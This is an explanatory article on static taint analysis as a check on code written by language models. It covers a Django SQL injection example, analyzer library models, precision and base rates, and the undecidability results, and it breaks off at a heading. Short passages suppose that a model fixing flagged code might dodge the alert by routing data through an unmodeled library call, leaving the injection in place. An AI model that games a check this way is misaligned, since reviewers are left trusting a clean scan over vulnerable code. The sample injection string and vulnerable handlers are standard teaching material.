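# Static data-flow analysis as a security check on AI-generated source code

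## How a data-flow analyzer checks source code

Static analysis examines a program's code without running it. The security industry sells it as static application security testing, or SAST. Much of that testing relies on data-flow analysis, which computes which values can reach which points of a program. The most important form here is taint analysis, which follows untrusted data from where it enters a program (a source) to an operation where it could do harm (a sink). The analyzer raises an alert if it finds a route from a source to a sink and nothing along the way makes the data safe.

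Language models now write a great deal of source code, and taint analysis is an obvious way to check it. The analysis needs no running server or test inputs, and it works the same way whether a person or a model wrote the code. But it is wrong fairly often, flagging some harmless code and missing some flaws. No analyzer can eliminate both kinds of error, because the underlying question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every program. How much this matters depends on where the errors come from, which the example below shows, and on what people do with an alert.

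### A web handler, line by line

A web handler is a function a server runs when a request comes in. The one below, written in Python with the Django web framework, resembles the example in GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources*. It takes a list of names from the request and looks them up in a database, using the query language SQL.

```
 1  def quote(text):
 2      return "'" + text + "'"
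 3
 4  def list_users(request):
 5      names = request.GET.getlist("name")
 6      if names:
 7          where = "name = ''"
 8          for n in names:
 9              where = where + " OR name = " + quote(n)
10      else:
11          where = "active = 1"
12      sql = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE " + where
13      cursor = connection.cursor()
14      cursor.execute(sql)
15      return render(request, "users.html", {"rows": cursor.fetchall()})
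```

The handler pastes the visitor's text straight into the query. If a visitor sends `' OR '1'='1` as a name, the query ends in `name = '' OR '1'='1'`, which is true of every row, so the database returns the whole table. This flaw is SQL injection, number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard list of software flaw types.

An analyzer starts by turning the source code into a control-flow graph. The nodes are statements, and an arrow connects one statement to another if the second can run directly after the first. Line 6 has arrows to lines 7 and 11. Line 8 has an arrow to line 9 for when another name remains, and one to line 12 for when none does. Line 9 has an arrow back to line 8.

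Next the analyzer attaches a fact to each statement: the set of variables that may hold tainted data once the statement has run. Line 5 reads the request, which is a source, so `names` goes into the set. After that, two rules do all the work. For a statement *s* that assigns an expression *e* to a variable *x*:

- in(*s*) = the union of out(*q*) over every statement *q* with an arrow into *s*
- out(*s*) = in(*s*) with *x* added if *e* uses tainted data, and with *x* removed if it does not

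Where two routes through the code meet, the union marks a variable as tainted if either route taints it. The analyzer starts with empty sets, applies the rules to every line in turn, and repeats until a full pass changes nothing.

| After line | Tainted variables, pass 1 | Tainted variables, pass 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | names | names |
| 7 | names | names |
| 8 | names, n | names, n, where |
| 9 | names, n, where | names, n, where |
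| 11 | names | names |
| 12 | names, n | names, n, where, sql |
| 14 | no alert | alert |

The analyzer needs repeated passes because of the loop. On pass 1, the set for line 9 is still empty when the analyzer reaches line 8, so `where` looks clean there, as does `sql` on line 12, and the analyzer reports nothing at line 14. But line 9 then taints `where`. Pass 2 carries the taint back to line 8, out of the loop to line 12, and into `sql`, which line 14 passes to the database. Pass 3 adds nothing, so the analysis ends. It must end eventually because the program has a finite number of lines and variables, and later passes only add to the sets. Nyx's *Taint analysis*, part of the manual for a small open-source analyzer, summarizes this by describing the engine as a "monotone forward dataflow over a finite lattice".

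Line 9 also calls a function, `quote`. Analyzing the body of `quote` at every call takes a lot of computation in a large program, so analyzers usually use a summary instead. The analyzer works through `quote` once, records that taint in its argument comes out in its result, and applies that record at each call.

CodeQL, the engine behind GitHub's code scanning, builds a data-flow graph whose nodes carry values and whose edges show where a value can go next. GitHub's *About data flow analysis* gives the example of `x || y`, where one edge runs from `x` to the whole expression and another from `y`, because the expression may evaluate to either. Taint tracking adds edges for steps that change a value without making it trustworthy. If `x` is tainted and `y = x + 1`, `y` has a different value, but an attacker still influences it.

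Joern, an open-source analysis platform, can trace dependencies backwards from each sink towards the sources, using an engine described in *Scalable Language Agnostic Taint Tracking using Explicit Data Dependencies* (Baker Effendi, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025). The engine splits the search into tasks that each stay inside one function, so that several processor cores can share them. When a chain of calls exceeds a set depth, the engine stops and over-approximates the rest.

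### Library models and sanitizers

The analyzer uses library models to identify `request.GET` as untrusted input and `execute` as the call that runs SQL, because nothing in the fifteen lines identifies them as such. These models are hand-written or inferred descriptions of functions whose code the analyzer does not read. GitHub's *Analyzing data flow in Python* lists predefined classes for remote input and SQL execution. With these classes, a query needs little more than a definition of its sources and sinks.

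The models are rows in a table, and GitHub's *Customizing library models for Java and Kotlin* gives several examples. One row marks the first argument of `execute`, in Java's standard database package, as a sink for SQL injection. Another marks data received from a network socket as a remote source. Two rows for `concat`, which joins two strings, specify that taint passes from either string to the result. A "neutral" row records that no data flows through a call that fetches the current time.

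These tables also determine which data counts as untrusted. By default, CodeQL includes only remote sources, such as network requests. It treats text from a local file, an environment variable or the program's own database as untainted unless someone enables those sources. A default scan may therefore find no tainted path when one handler stores an attacker's string in the database and another reads it later.

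A sanitizer is code that makes tainted data safe before it reaches a sink. GitHub's *CodeQL now supports sanitizers and validators in models-as-data* (2026) describes two forms in CodeQL. A barrier is a function whose output CodeQL treats as clean, such as one that escapes special characters. A barrier guard is a function that returns true or false, and taint stops on the branch where the check has passed. Each barrier or barrier guard applies to a particular kind of vulnerability, so a function that makes text safe for a web page does not make it safe for a database query. Until April 2026, users had to write CodeQL code to declare their own sanitizers, but they can now do so with a few lines in a configuration file.

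The analyzer does not verify that a function declared as a sanitizer makes its input safe. If a programmer rewrites `quote` to double every quotation mark inside the text, which is how standard SQL escapes them, the handler may now be safe. But the summary of `quote` still shows taint passing through it, so the alert stays until someone declares `quote` a sanitizer. Declaring the original `quote` a sanitizer is a worse mistake, because it removes the alert while leaving the code open to injection.

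The usual fix is to keep data out of the query string. In `cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = %s", [n])`, the name is a separate argument, which the database connector inserts safely. Only the first argument is a sink, so the analyzer raises no alert. GitHub's example page also includes a variant with quotation marks around the `%s`. The connector adds its own quotation marks, the two pairs cancel out, and the query is open to injection again. The analysis traced above would miss this flaw because no tainted data enters the query string in the source code.

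When the analyzer raises an alert, it normally attaches the route the tainted data took. For the handler, this runs from `request.GET` through `names`, `n`, `quote`, `where` and `sql` to `execute`. The route is often the most useful part of the alert, because a reader can check it step by step. The alert may not show every route, though. Semgrep, another widely used analyzer, tracks every way that taint can reach a sink but prints only one trace.

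### A false alarm and a miss

If line 6 were `if len(names) < 0:` instead, lines 7 to 9 would never run, because no list has a negative length. Every visitor would get the list of active users, and the injection would be gone. But the control-flow graph would be the same, with an arrow from line 6 to line 7, so the analyzer would compute the same table of facts and raise the same alert, which would now be a false alarm.

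Semgrep's *data flow overview* acknowledges this limit, saying that the engine considers all paths, "even though some may not be feasible". The general reason, according to *The Decidability and Complexity of Interleaved Bidirected Dyck Reachability* (Kjelstrøm and Pavlogiannis, 2021), is that an analyzer replaces the program with a simpler model, such as a graph, which typically allows executions that the program does not. A more precise analyzer could rule out this condition, but code can always contain a harder one.

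Besides infeasible branches, imprecise tracking of lists can cause false alarms. *ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) shows one that CodeQL raises on the OWASP Benchmark, a suite of small Java test programs. The program puts three strings into a list: a safe one, the attacker's, and another safe one. It deletes the first and then reads the item in position 1 (counting from 0), which is the last safe string, so the attacker's text never gets into the query. An analyzer would have to track each position in the list to establish this, and many do not. Joern's engine, for instance, treats the whole list as tainted if any item is.

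For a miss, put line 6 back and change line 9 instead:

```
 9              where = where + " OR name = " + sqltext.quote(n)
```

Here `sqltext` is an imaginary third-party package whose `quote` function does exactly what the local one did, so the attack still works. But the analyzer does not read the package's code and has no model for it, so it must use a default. Baker Effendi and colleagues describe the two options: treat the unknown call as having no effect, or as tainting everything.

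CodeQL takes the first approach. *Multi-Agent Taint Specification Extraction for Vulnerability Detection* (Ghebremichael, Vasan and colleagues, 2026), which studies CodeQL on JavaScript, reports that it cuts taint flows at library boundaries unless a model specifies otherwise. Under that default, CodeQL treats the result of `sqltext.quote(n)` as untainted, so `where` is also untainted and no taint reaches `execute`. The scan raises no alert, even though the handler exposes its table to anyone who sends a request.

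Joern assumes that an external function without a model spreads taint, so it would raise the alert. This assumption can also produce false alarms. Joern's *Custom Data-Flow Semantics* gives the example of a program that calls `x = foo.bar(a, b)`, where `a` is malicious and `bar` is an external function that passes taint only from `a` to `x`. Without a model, Joern also taints `b` and `foo`, and anything the program later does with those two can trigger a false alarm. Adding a model for a library call therefore mostly reveals missing flows in CodeQL, whereas in Joern it mostly removes false ones.

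The shortage of library models is a serious practical constraint. A typical package in npm, the main JavaScript library collection, depends directly or indirectly on about 80 others, Ghebremichael and colleagues note, and npm holds over 3 million packages. Nobody can write models for that many packages by hand. Even very popular libraries can lack them. In May 2024 a user complained, in GitHub's *Python SQL Injection not being detected for CWE-089*, that CodeQL had raised no alert on a query built from strings. According to a reply, one reason was that CodeQL had no model of DataFrames from pandas, the standard Python library for tabular data. CodeQL gained SQL injection models for pandas about a year later, according to GitHub's *CodeQL 2.22.0 (2025-06-11)* (2025).

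An analyzer can also miss a flaw when no library is involved, if it cannot work out which function a call will run. Ghebremichael and colleagues examine one such case, a 320-line JavaScript program called `mrk.js` that turns lightly marked-up text into web pages. It has a cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker's script run in another visitor's browser. The program chooses functions at run time in three places. It loops over a table of pattern handlers, passes results back through a callback, and looks up the function that draws each element by a computed name. CodeQL resolves none of these three calls, and each one breaks the path from source to sink. It also fails to recognize the source and the sink themselves. This kind of failure is not unusual, because JavaScript programs commonly choose functions at run time.

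### Data-flow tools and pattern matchers

Some tools called static analyzers are simpler and do none of this. Bandit, a free security checker for Python, builds a syntax tree for each file and runs small checks on the nodes, according to PyCQA's *Bandit*. Its check for SQL injection, documented in Bandit's *B608*, looks for SQL-like strings that the program assembles from pieces, but it does not trace where the pieces come from. A match gets low confidence, or medium confidence if the string is directly inside a call to `execute`.

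This check should flag line 12 of the handler. It should also flag line 12 in the false-alarm version and in the version with the unknown library, where a tool that stops tracking taint at library boundaries reports nothing. Bandit gets the library case right only because it doesn't analyze the library call. It would still flag the line if `where` were a fixed string on every path.

CodeQL follows the opposite rule, as a commenter explained in reply to the pandas complaint. A string that looks like dangerous SQL is a vulnerability only if it contains user-controlled data and reaches a place that executes it. A later commenter in the same discussion guessed that Bandit's approach gives more results and probably more false alarms.

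Whether Semgrep tracks data flow depends on the rules it runs. An ordinary rule matches a code pattern, while a rule containing the line `mode: taint` tracks taint using sources, sanitizers and sinks. The standard version does this within a single function, and only the Pro version follows data between functions and files. By default, taint passes from an unknown call's inputs to its output, which is closer to Joern's default than to CodeQL's.

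Studies often pool data-flow analyzers with pattern matchers, which makes their results harder to interpret. "A static analyzer flagged 30% of the programs" could mean that 30% contain a traced path from a visitor's input to a database, or only that 30% build SQL out of strings. If a study used Semgrep, it helps to know the rule set before interpreting the percentage.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

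An analyzer's recall, *r*, on a collection of programs is the share of vulnerable programs that it flags. Its false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of safe programs that it flags. The base rate, *p*, is the share of programs that are vulnerable before any check. Precision, which people who handle alerts care about most, is the share of flagged programs that are vulnerable.

Precision follows from the other three. Out of all programs, a share *rp* is vulnerable and flagged, and a share *f*(1 − *p*) is safe and flagged. So

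precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

An analyzer that flags 60% of vulnerable programs (*r* = 0.6) and 20% of safe ones (*f* = 0.2) is much less precise when few programs are vulnerable. If 40% of 1,000 programs are vulnerable, it flags 240 of the 400 vulnerable programs and 120 of the 600 safe ones, so 240 of its 360 flags are correct, a precision of about 67%. If only 2% are vulnerable, it flags 12 of the 20 vulnerable programs and 196 of the 980 safe ones, so 12 of its 208 flags are correct, a precision of about 6%.

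The analyzer's recall (*r*) and false-alarm rate (*f*) are the same at both base rates, so a flag multiplies the odds that a program is vulnerable by *r*/*f*, which is 3 here. Odds of 2 to 3 become 2 to 1, or 67% precision, and odds of 1 to 49 become 3 to 49, or about 6%. With recall unchanged, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 20% to about 0.6% to restore 67% precision at the lower base rate.

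A precision figure from one collection of code therefore cannot be applied to another without accounting for the base rate. Figures from test suites are especially likely to mislead, because test suites tend to contain a far higher share of vulnerable programs than everyday code does. The base rate also affects how reliable a clean result is. In the first collection, 160 of the 640 unflagged programs are vulnerable, or 25%. In the second, 8 of 792 are, or about 1%. A scan with no alerts is weak reassurance in the first collection and fairly good reassurance in the second, mostly because fewer programs in the second were vulnerable to begin with.

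Many studies count alerts rather than programs, and a single program can raise a dozen. Precision can still be calculated from alert counts, but a false-alarm rate also requires a definition of one safe unit of code. Recall depends on which flaws the analyzer's queries cover. GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.1 (2026-07-15)* (2026) runs 497 security queries covering 170 CWE entries by default, and recall is zero for any kind of flaw that no query covers, however good the engine is. Recall and the false-alarm rate also vary with the language, libraries and style of the code, so measured values for them need the same care as measured precision.

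### Blocking, ranking and repairing

Whether 6% precision is hopeless depends on what happens after the alert.

One option is to block code that raises an alert until somebody changes the code or overrides the alert. In the 2% collection, this stops 12 vulnerable programs and lets 8 through, but it also holds up 196 programs that had nothing wrong with them. Iranmanesh and colleagues describe the familiar result of such false alerts, "alert fatigue", in which developers stop trusting the tool and ignore even its correct alerts.

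Using the analyzer to rank programs for review requires much less accuracy. Suppose a reviewer has time to read 208 of the 1,000 programs. A random selection would contain about 4 vulnerable programs, while the 208 that the analyzer flagged contain 12. Even though 94% of its flags are false alarms, the analyzer triples the number of vulnerable programs the reviewer finds per hour, provided the reviewer can recognize a flaw on sight and does not assume the remaining 792 are safe.

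The last use is newer and suits code from language models. The alert, with its route from source to sink, goes back to the model as an instruction about what to repair. A false alarm does less harm here than at a gate because no person has to deal with it, though the model may rewrite safe code and break something. Missed vulnerabilities are as harmful as before, since the model gets no instruction to repair them.

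A model that receives the alert on line 14 might remove the injection by passing the query arguments separately, or it might instead replace `quote(n)` with `sqltext.quote(n)`. If the tool stops tracking taint at unknown library calls, either edit makes the alert disappear, so a clean second scan doesn't show whether the injection is gone. Telling the two edits apart requires another check, such as an exploit test, which runs the program and attacks it.

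## What the undecidability theorems prove

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. The theoretical limits on taint analysis all derive from this result, known as the undecidability of the halting problem.

Suppose a function `halts(p, i)` always returned the right answer to whether program `p` stops on input `i`. Someone could then write a program D that takes a program `p`, calls `halts(p, p)` and does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is yes and stopping if it is no. When D runs on its own text, it loops if `halts` returns yes and stops if `halts` returns no. Either answer is wrong, so no such function exists.

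### Why no analyzer is exact

Now take any program P and any input i, and put them in a web handler:

```
 1  def probe(request):
 2      simulate(P, i)
 3      cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + request.GET["name"] + "'")
```

Line 2 runs P on i one step at a time inside the handler's own memory, so P cannot touch the request or the database. The visitor's text reaches `execute` if and only if P stops. An analyzer that gave the right answer for every handler would therefore solve the halting problem.

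The simple analyzer from the previous section would flag every handler of this kind, because the handler's control-flow graph has an arrow from line 2 to line 3. It would never miss the flaw, but it would raise a false alarm whenever P doesn't stop.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, extends the halting result to almost every question about what programs do. A property is semantic if it depends only on the function a program computes. The theorem is that an algorithm can decide a semantic property only if every program has it or no program does. "Returns 0 on some input" is semantic and true of only some programs, so no algorithm can decide it. "Contains an `if` statement" is a property of the text, and a short script can check it. Bandit can also check the text exactly for SQL-like strings built from pieces, but the result doesn't settle whether the program is vulnerable.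 Whether a visitor can change the query that a handler sends is a semantic property, provided the query counts as part of the program's output.

In *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato (2018) prove a version of Rice's theorem for program analyzers. Their analyzer takes a program, always finishes, and returns one assertion, such as "the output is between 1 and 5", from a fixed set. The analyzer is sound if the assertion it returns is always true of the program, and precise if that assertion is also the strongest true one in the set. For assertions about input and output, they prove that a sound and precise analyzer exists only if the set is trivial, meaning that each assertion in it holds for all programs or for none. Choosing the facts to track more cleverly therefore does not avoid the limit. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since an analyzer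 that always returns "anything may happen" is sound.

The undecidability theorems assume unlimited memory. A machine with one gigabyte of memory has a finite number of states, so in principle a checker could run a program until it stopped or repeated a state. But there are about 2 to the power of 8 billion states, too many to check this way in practice.

### Assuming that every branch can be taken

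The `probe` handler is hard to analyze because nobody can tell in general whether execution gets past line 2. Most analyzers assume that it does, and that both sides of every branch can run. Muth and Debray (1996) write in *On The Complexity of Function Pointer May-Alias Analysis* that this assumption usually avoids the undecidability, and that researchers typically define a "precise" analysis relative to it.

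By that standard, the table of tainted variables for `list_users` in the previous section is exact. Every variable it marks is tainted along at least one route through the graph. Merging the facts where routes meet loses no precision, because applying a rule to the merged set gives the same result as applying it to each set separately and then merging the results.

Programs with references are harder:

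```
 1  box = Form()
 2  copy = box
 3  copy.text = request.GET["name"]
 4  cursor.execute(box.text)
```

Line 3 taints `box.text` without mentioning `box`, because `box` and `copy` are aliases, or two names for one object. *Alias Analysis* (Collberg, 2011) defines two forms of aliasing. Two references *may alias* at a point in the program if at least one execution path to that point leaves them referring to the same memory location, and they *must alias* if every path does.

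Taint analysis needs may-alias information to spread taint from `copy.text` to `box.text`, and must-alias information to remove it. If the program later writes a safe string to `copy.text`, the analysis can mark `box.text` clean only if `copy` and `box` certainly refer to the same object.

No algorithm can solve may-alias or must-alias exactly for languages with `if` statements, loops, dynamic storage and recursive data structures, which include nearly every language in common use. Landi (1992), in *Undecidability of Static Analysis*, proved that may-alias is undecidable and that must-alias is not even recursively enumerable. Ramalingam's *The Undecidability of Aliasing* (1994) gives simpler proofs of both results.

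If two references may alias, some finite route through the program demonstrates it, and a search through longer and longer routes eventually finds that route. If no such route exists, the search never ends. Must-alias is a claim about every route, and a program with a loop can have infinitely many, so no search procedure can eventually confirm every true case.

Landi's undecidability results hold "even when all paths are executable", so the usual simplification of assuming that every path can execute doesn't make the analysis decidable. A loop can build a linked structure of any size, which can hold an unbounded record of the program's computation even if the analysis ignores branch conditions.

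Even where exact analysis is possible, it can take too long to be practical. Muth and Debray study programs that store functions in variables and call them later, but have no arrays or records. The exact analysis is decidable if every branch can run, but in the worst case it takes time exponential in the size of the program. In one of their examples, a branch sets `x` to a function that returns its argument and `y` to a function that always returns `nil`, or the other way round. The program then applies `x` to `y`. The result is `nil` in both cases, but an analyzer that tracks `x` and `y` separately cannot establish this.

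Even if the analyzer tracks the variables separately, its worst-case running time is still exponential. The running time becomes polynomial if the analyzer also stops tracking which caller a function returns to, but the analysis may become much less precise. This matters for programs like `mrk.js`, which makes three function choices at run time that CodeQL couldn't resolve.

### Two kinds of brackets

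Reps (2000), in *Undecidability of Context-Sensitive Data-Dependence Analysis*, found a sharper limit concerning two features that almost any good taint analysis should have. These are field sensitivity, which means tracking the parts of a data structure separately, and context sensitivity, which means matching each function's return to the place that called it.

Reps illustrates the first with two lines of code:

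```
c = cons(a, b)
d = car(c)
```

In `c = cons(a, b); d = car(c)`, `cons` builds a pair and `car` returns its first half, so `d` depends on `a` but not on `b`. A graph with arrows from each assignment's inputs to its result has paths to `d` from both `a` and `b`, so `d` wrongly seems to depend on both. Labeling the arrows with brackets fixes this. The arrow from `a` to `c` gets `[1`, the arrow from `b` to `c` gets `[2`, and the arrow from `c` to `d` gets `]1`. The analyzer keeps only paths whose brackets match, so it keeps the path from `a`, labeled `[1 ]1`, and discards the path from `b`, labeled `[2 ]1`.

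The same trick works for function calls, with a round bracket that opens at the call and closes at the return. The following program, adapted from Conrado, Kjelstrøm and colleagues (2024), in *Program Analysis via Multiple Context Free Language Reachability*, needs both kinds:

```
 1  def tie(x, y):
 2      p = Pair()
 3      p.first = x
 4      p.second = y
 5      return p
 6
 7  def foo(a, b):
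 8      q = tie(a, b)
 9      return q.first
10
11  def bar(d):
12      r = tie(d, 7)
13      return r.second
```

Without labels, the graph has a path from each of `a`, `b` and `d` to the result of each of `foo` and `bar`. Only one of those six flows is real:

| Possible flow | Brackets along the path | Calls match | Fields match |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a` to result of `foo` | `(8 [first )8 ]first` | yes | yes |
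| `b` to result of `foo` | `(8 [second )8 ]first` | yes | no |
| `d` to result of `foo` | `(12 [first )8 ]first` | no | yes |
| `a` to result of `bar` | `(8 [first )12 ]second` | no | no |
| `b` to result of `bar` | `(8 [second )12 ]second` | no | yes |
| `d` to result of `bar` | `(12 [first )12 ]second` | yes | no |

Strings of matched brackets form a Dyck language. A checker can recognize such a string with a single stack, pushing each opening bracket and popping it when its partner arrives. Finding every pair of nodes in a graph joined by a path whose labels form a matched string is also tractable. It takes O(*n*³/log *n*) time for *n* nodes, according to *Context-Sensitive Data-Dependence Analysis via Linear Conjunctive Language Reachability* (Zhang and Su, 2017).

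One way to match both calls and fields is to run the analysis once for each, then keep the flows that pass both. This works for the six flows above, but it can fail when many paths join two nodes. Conrado and colleagues show part of a real Android taint graph where one path between two nodes matches on calls and another matches on fields, but no path matches on both. Separate runs would report a flow between those nodes that doesn't exist.

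Reps proved, by a reduction from Post's correspondence problem, that no algorithm can always decide whether a single path satisfies both requirements. Shukla's *Post's correspondence problem* defines the input as a collection of string pairs. The task is to line up one or more of the pairs, repeats allowed, so that the left-hand strings read in order spell the same text as the right-hand strings. For example, using (a, ab) and then (bc, c) gives "abc" on both sides. No algorithm can decide for every collection of pairs whether a solution exists.

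Any set of pairs can be turned into a program. For these two, it looks like this:

```
 1  def f(x):
 2      if coin():
 3          return more(B(A(x))).a      # pair (a, ab)
 4      return g(C(x)).b                # pair (bc, c)
 5
 6  def g(x):
 7      return more(x).c
 8
 9  def more(x):
10      if coin():
11          return x
12      return f(x)
```

`A(x)` makes an object with one field, `a`, that holds `x`, and `B` and `C` do the same for fields `b` and `c`. `coin()` can return either result. Each time the program uses a pair, it wraps `x` once for each letter of the second string and leaves one field read pending for each letter of the first. When the recursion ends, the pending reads run in reverse order and remove the wrappers. They succeed and leave the bare `x` only if the two concatenated strings are the same.

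If `x` is a visitor's text, then `f` can return that text itself exactly when the pairs have a solution. An analyzer that was always right about such programs would therefore solve Post's problem. The difficulty comes from combining the two requirements, since matching calls with returns keeps the pending reads in order and matching writes with reads checks the letters. Infeasible branches don't contribute to it, because every branch in the program can go either way.

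Forster, Heiter and Smolka (2017), in *Verification of PCP-Related Computational Reductions in Coq*, used a proof assistant to check the chain of reductions from the halting problem to Post's problem, and then to the problem of whether two context-free grammars generate a common string. This leaves little doubt about the underlying mathematics. Concurrency creates a similar conflict. *Context-sensitive synchronization-sensitive analysis is undecidable* shows that an analyzer cannot exactly account for both the matching of calls with returns and the points where parallel tasks wait for each other.

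### What analyzers compute instead

The simplest response is to drop one of the two requirements. *Optimal Dyck Reachability for Data-Dependence and Alias Analysis* (2019), for example, tracks fields exactly and ignores calling context. A more common approach is to match one kind of bracket exactly and the other only to a limited depth. An analyzer might record only the last three calls and assume that deeper returns can go to any caller.

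Zhang and Su instead state the exact problem and solve it approximately. Their algorithm takes O(*mn*) time on a graph with *n* nodes and *m* arrows. It never misses a path that satisfies both requirements, though it may also report paths that don't. It was faster and more precise than the standard method on an alias analysis for Java and a taint analysis for Android.

Other researchers have looked for the exact point where the problem becomes undecidable. If a language has only one kind of bracket, a count of the open ones can replace the stack. Another possible simplification is to make the graph bidirected, so that every arrow has a partner in the other direction with the complementary bracket. Many analyses of pointers and modifiable data already use such graphs. Kjelstrøm and Pavlogiannis worked out most of the bidirected cases:

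| What the analysis matches exactly | Ordinary graph | Bidirected graph |
|---|---|---|
| Two counters | polynomial time | O(*n*³ · α(*n*)) |
| One stack and one counter | decidable | decidable, and O(*n*² · α(*n*)) if the count stays within a fixed multiple of *n* |
| Two stacks | undecidable | undecidable |

The function α grows so slowly that it is effectively a small constant. Reachability with one stack and one counter on ordinary graphs was an open problem until Bizière and Czerwiński (2024) proved it decidable in *Reachability in One-Dimensional Pushdown Vector Addition Systems is Decidable*. *PVASS Reachability is Decidable* (2025) extends the result to one stack with several counters. Reachability with two full stacks is undecidable even on bidirected graphs, and a pointer analysis that is both context-sensitive and field-sensitive needs two full stacks.

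Kjelstrøm and Pavlogiannis also ran their algorithms on graphs from 11 Java programs. For one stack and one bounded counter, they compared their result with a much cruder method that uses a single stack for all brackets and so misses some connections. The two methods found the same number of connected groups of nodes in four programs. The counts differed by one or two in six others, and by 19 out of about 28,000 in the last. This suggests that the paths that make the theory hard are rare in ordinary code, though it doesn't measure the error on the full two-stack problem.

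Conrado and colleagues test this more directly by approximating the full problem from below. They use multiple context-free grammars, which can parse several separate pieces of a string at once. Increasing the number of pieces, *d*, finds more of the real paths, and every real path is found at some *d*. The running time for their grammars is O(*n*³ᵈ), so adding one to *d* multiplies this bound by *n*³. At every *d*, the method reports only paths that meet both requirements.

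They then compared this lower bound with an existing upper bound on 11 Android taint benchmarks. When the two bounds agree, the answer is exact, even though no algorithm gives an exact answer in general. The bounds agreed on 8 of the 11 benchmarks. On the other three, the lower bound included 94.3% of the flows in the upper bound, so at most 5.7% of those flows were false. The exact answers are exact only for the graph, which can still contain branches that never run or lack arrows for library calls that nobody has modeled.

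### The argument from undecidability

People sometimes go straight from these theorems to the conclusion that static analysis is not a dependable check. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. No algorithm decides correctly, for every program, whether tainted data reaches a sink.
2. So every analyzer is wrong about some programs.
3. A check that is wrong about some programs is unreliable.
4. So an analyzer is an unreliable check on code written by a language model.

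The undecidability theorems imply that every analyzer is wrong about some programs, unless it sometimes answers "don't know" or never finishes. An analyzer that always answers yes or no must in fact be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, someone could add a list of corrections and make it exact, which the theorems rule out.

I think most of the argument's appeal comes from confusing "infinitely many" with "a large share".

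The undecidability theorems don't set an error rate for the programs that people or models actually write. An analysis can be wrong about infinitely many programs and still rarely be wrong about these, just as infinitely many whole numbers are powers of two but only 20 of the first million are. Showing that an analysis is unreliable therefore requires measuring how often it is wrong about the programs people or models write. The Android results are a small example of how an analysis can be wrong about some programs without being unreliable.

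The theorems also allow an analyzer to make only one kind of error, either false alarms or missed flaws. An analyzer that flags every program containing a sink has perfect recall, and one that never raises an alert has no false alarms. Both are useless, but many sound analyzers raise fewer false alarms than the first, and the theorems set no minimum false-alarm rate for any particular collection of code. GrammaTech, which sells static analyzers, goes further and argues that once a tool may occasionally be wrong, nothing prevents it from being as accurate as its makers like. The contradiction in the proof doesn't rule out such a tool, but that doesn't show that anyone can build one at a reasonable cost.

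Many real errors have nothing to do with undecidability. The analyzer in the previous section missed the injection through `sqltext.quote` because it had no model of that function, and adding one row to a table would fix this. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) describes the same problem in programs that call a language model while they run, where the analyzer has no summary of how the prompt affects the reply.

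If undecidability were enough to disqualify data-flow analysis, it would also disqualify every other automated check of program behavior. A language model that reviews code is also an algorithm, so it cannot be right about every program either. An exploit test can show that a flaw is real, but a failed attack doesn't prove that no attack would work. One way around undecidability is to accept only code that the checker can verify, which means rejecting some safe programs.

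Missed flaws are more worrying when the check influences which code gets written. An analyzer that can miss flaws will pass some vulnerable programs, and a model that keeps editing until the alert disappears may produce one of them more often than ordinary coding would. An error rate measured on ordinary code would then be too low. The theorems don't show that this happens, and it can't happen if the analyzer is sound for the flaw in question, because then no edit removes the alert without removing the flaw.

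### Soundiness

Livshits, Vardoulakis and colleagues (2015) point out in *In Defense of Soundiness* that users expect soundness, but almost all practical whole-program analyzers lack it. They describe the usual practice as "treating soundness as an engineering choice".

A "soundy" analyzer covers every possible behavior of most language features but deliberately ignores some behaviors of a few difficult ones. A standard example is reflection, which lets a program choose a class or function by a name held in a string. In Python, `getattr(module, name)(x)` calls the function whose name is stored in `name`. If a sound analyzer has no information about `name`, it must assume that the call could run any function in the module, and the taint may then spread through much of the program. Ignoring the call keeps the number of alerts manageable but misses any flaw that passes through it.

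Some analyses compromise between these extremes. Smaragdakis, who co-wrote the manifesto, describes one that infers the likely class of an object from how the program uses it later. If a Java program creates an object from a class name in a string and then treats the object as an `Event`, the class is probably a kind of `Event`. Another of his analyses is fully sound, but only for parts of the program.

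The theorems permit an analyzer that misses nothing, so they don't force tools to be soundy. Tool makers give up soundness because keeping it would mean more false alarms and longer running times. This weakens one reply to the argument from undecidability, because a soundy analyzer both misses flaws and raises false alarms, even though the theorems would allow it to make only one of these errors.

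A scan with no alerts rules out the flaws the analyzer covers if the analyzer is sound, but if it is only soundy, the program must also avoid the features that the tool ignores. Users therefore need to know what those features are, and Livshits and colleagues ask researchers to state where their analyses are unsound. CodeQL makes the same kind of choice when, by default, it stops tracking taint at library calls it has no model for. This affects far more programs than reflection does, because most programs call libraries.

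## Accepting only code that can be shown safe

A gate that accepts only programs it can prove safe gets around the undecidability theorems because it doesn't have to classify every program correctly. It never lets through a flaw of the kind it covers, but it also rejects some safe programs, which their authors then have to rewrite.

Programmers already work under gates like this, usually without thinking of them as security checks.

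### Definite assignment in Java

A Java program may not read a local variable before giving it a value. Whether this would ever happen is undecidable, so the Java specification asks a stricter question: does every path through the code assign the variable before the read? Oracle's *Chapter 16. Definite Assignment* compares two versions of a method with a true-or-false parameter called `flag`:

```
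int k;                        int k;
if (flag) k = 3;              if (flag) k = 3;
else k = 4;                   if (!flag) k = 4;
System.out.println(k);        System.out.println(k);
```

Both versions always print 3 or 4, but the compiler accepts only the one on the left. On the right, one path skips both assignments. The program never takes that path, whatever the value of `flag`, but the rules ignore the values of expressions, apart from constants such as `true`.

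The calculation is almost the same as the one for tainted variables in `list_users`, but it uses an intersection instead of a union. Where two routes meet, a variable counts as assigned only if both routes assign it.

Refusing the right-hand version is a false alarm caused by an infeasible path, like the alert on `len(names) < 0`. It does little harm because the repair takes seconds. The specification also defines the rules, so every compiler gives the same result and programmers can learn what passes.

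### Astrée

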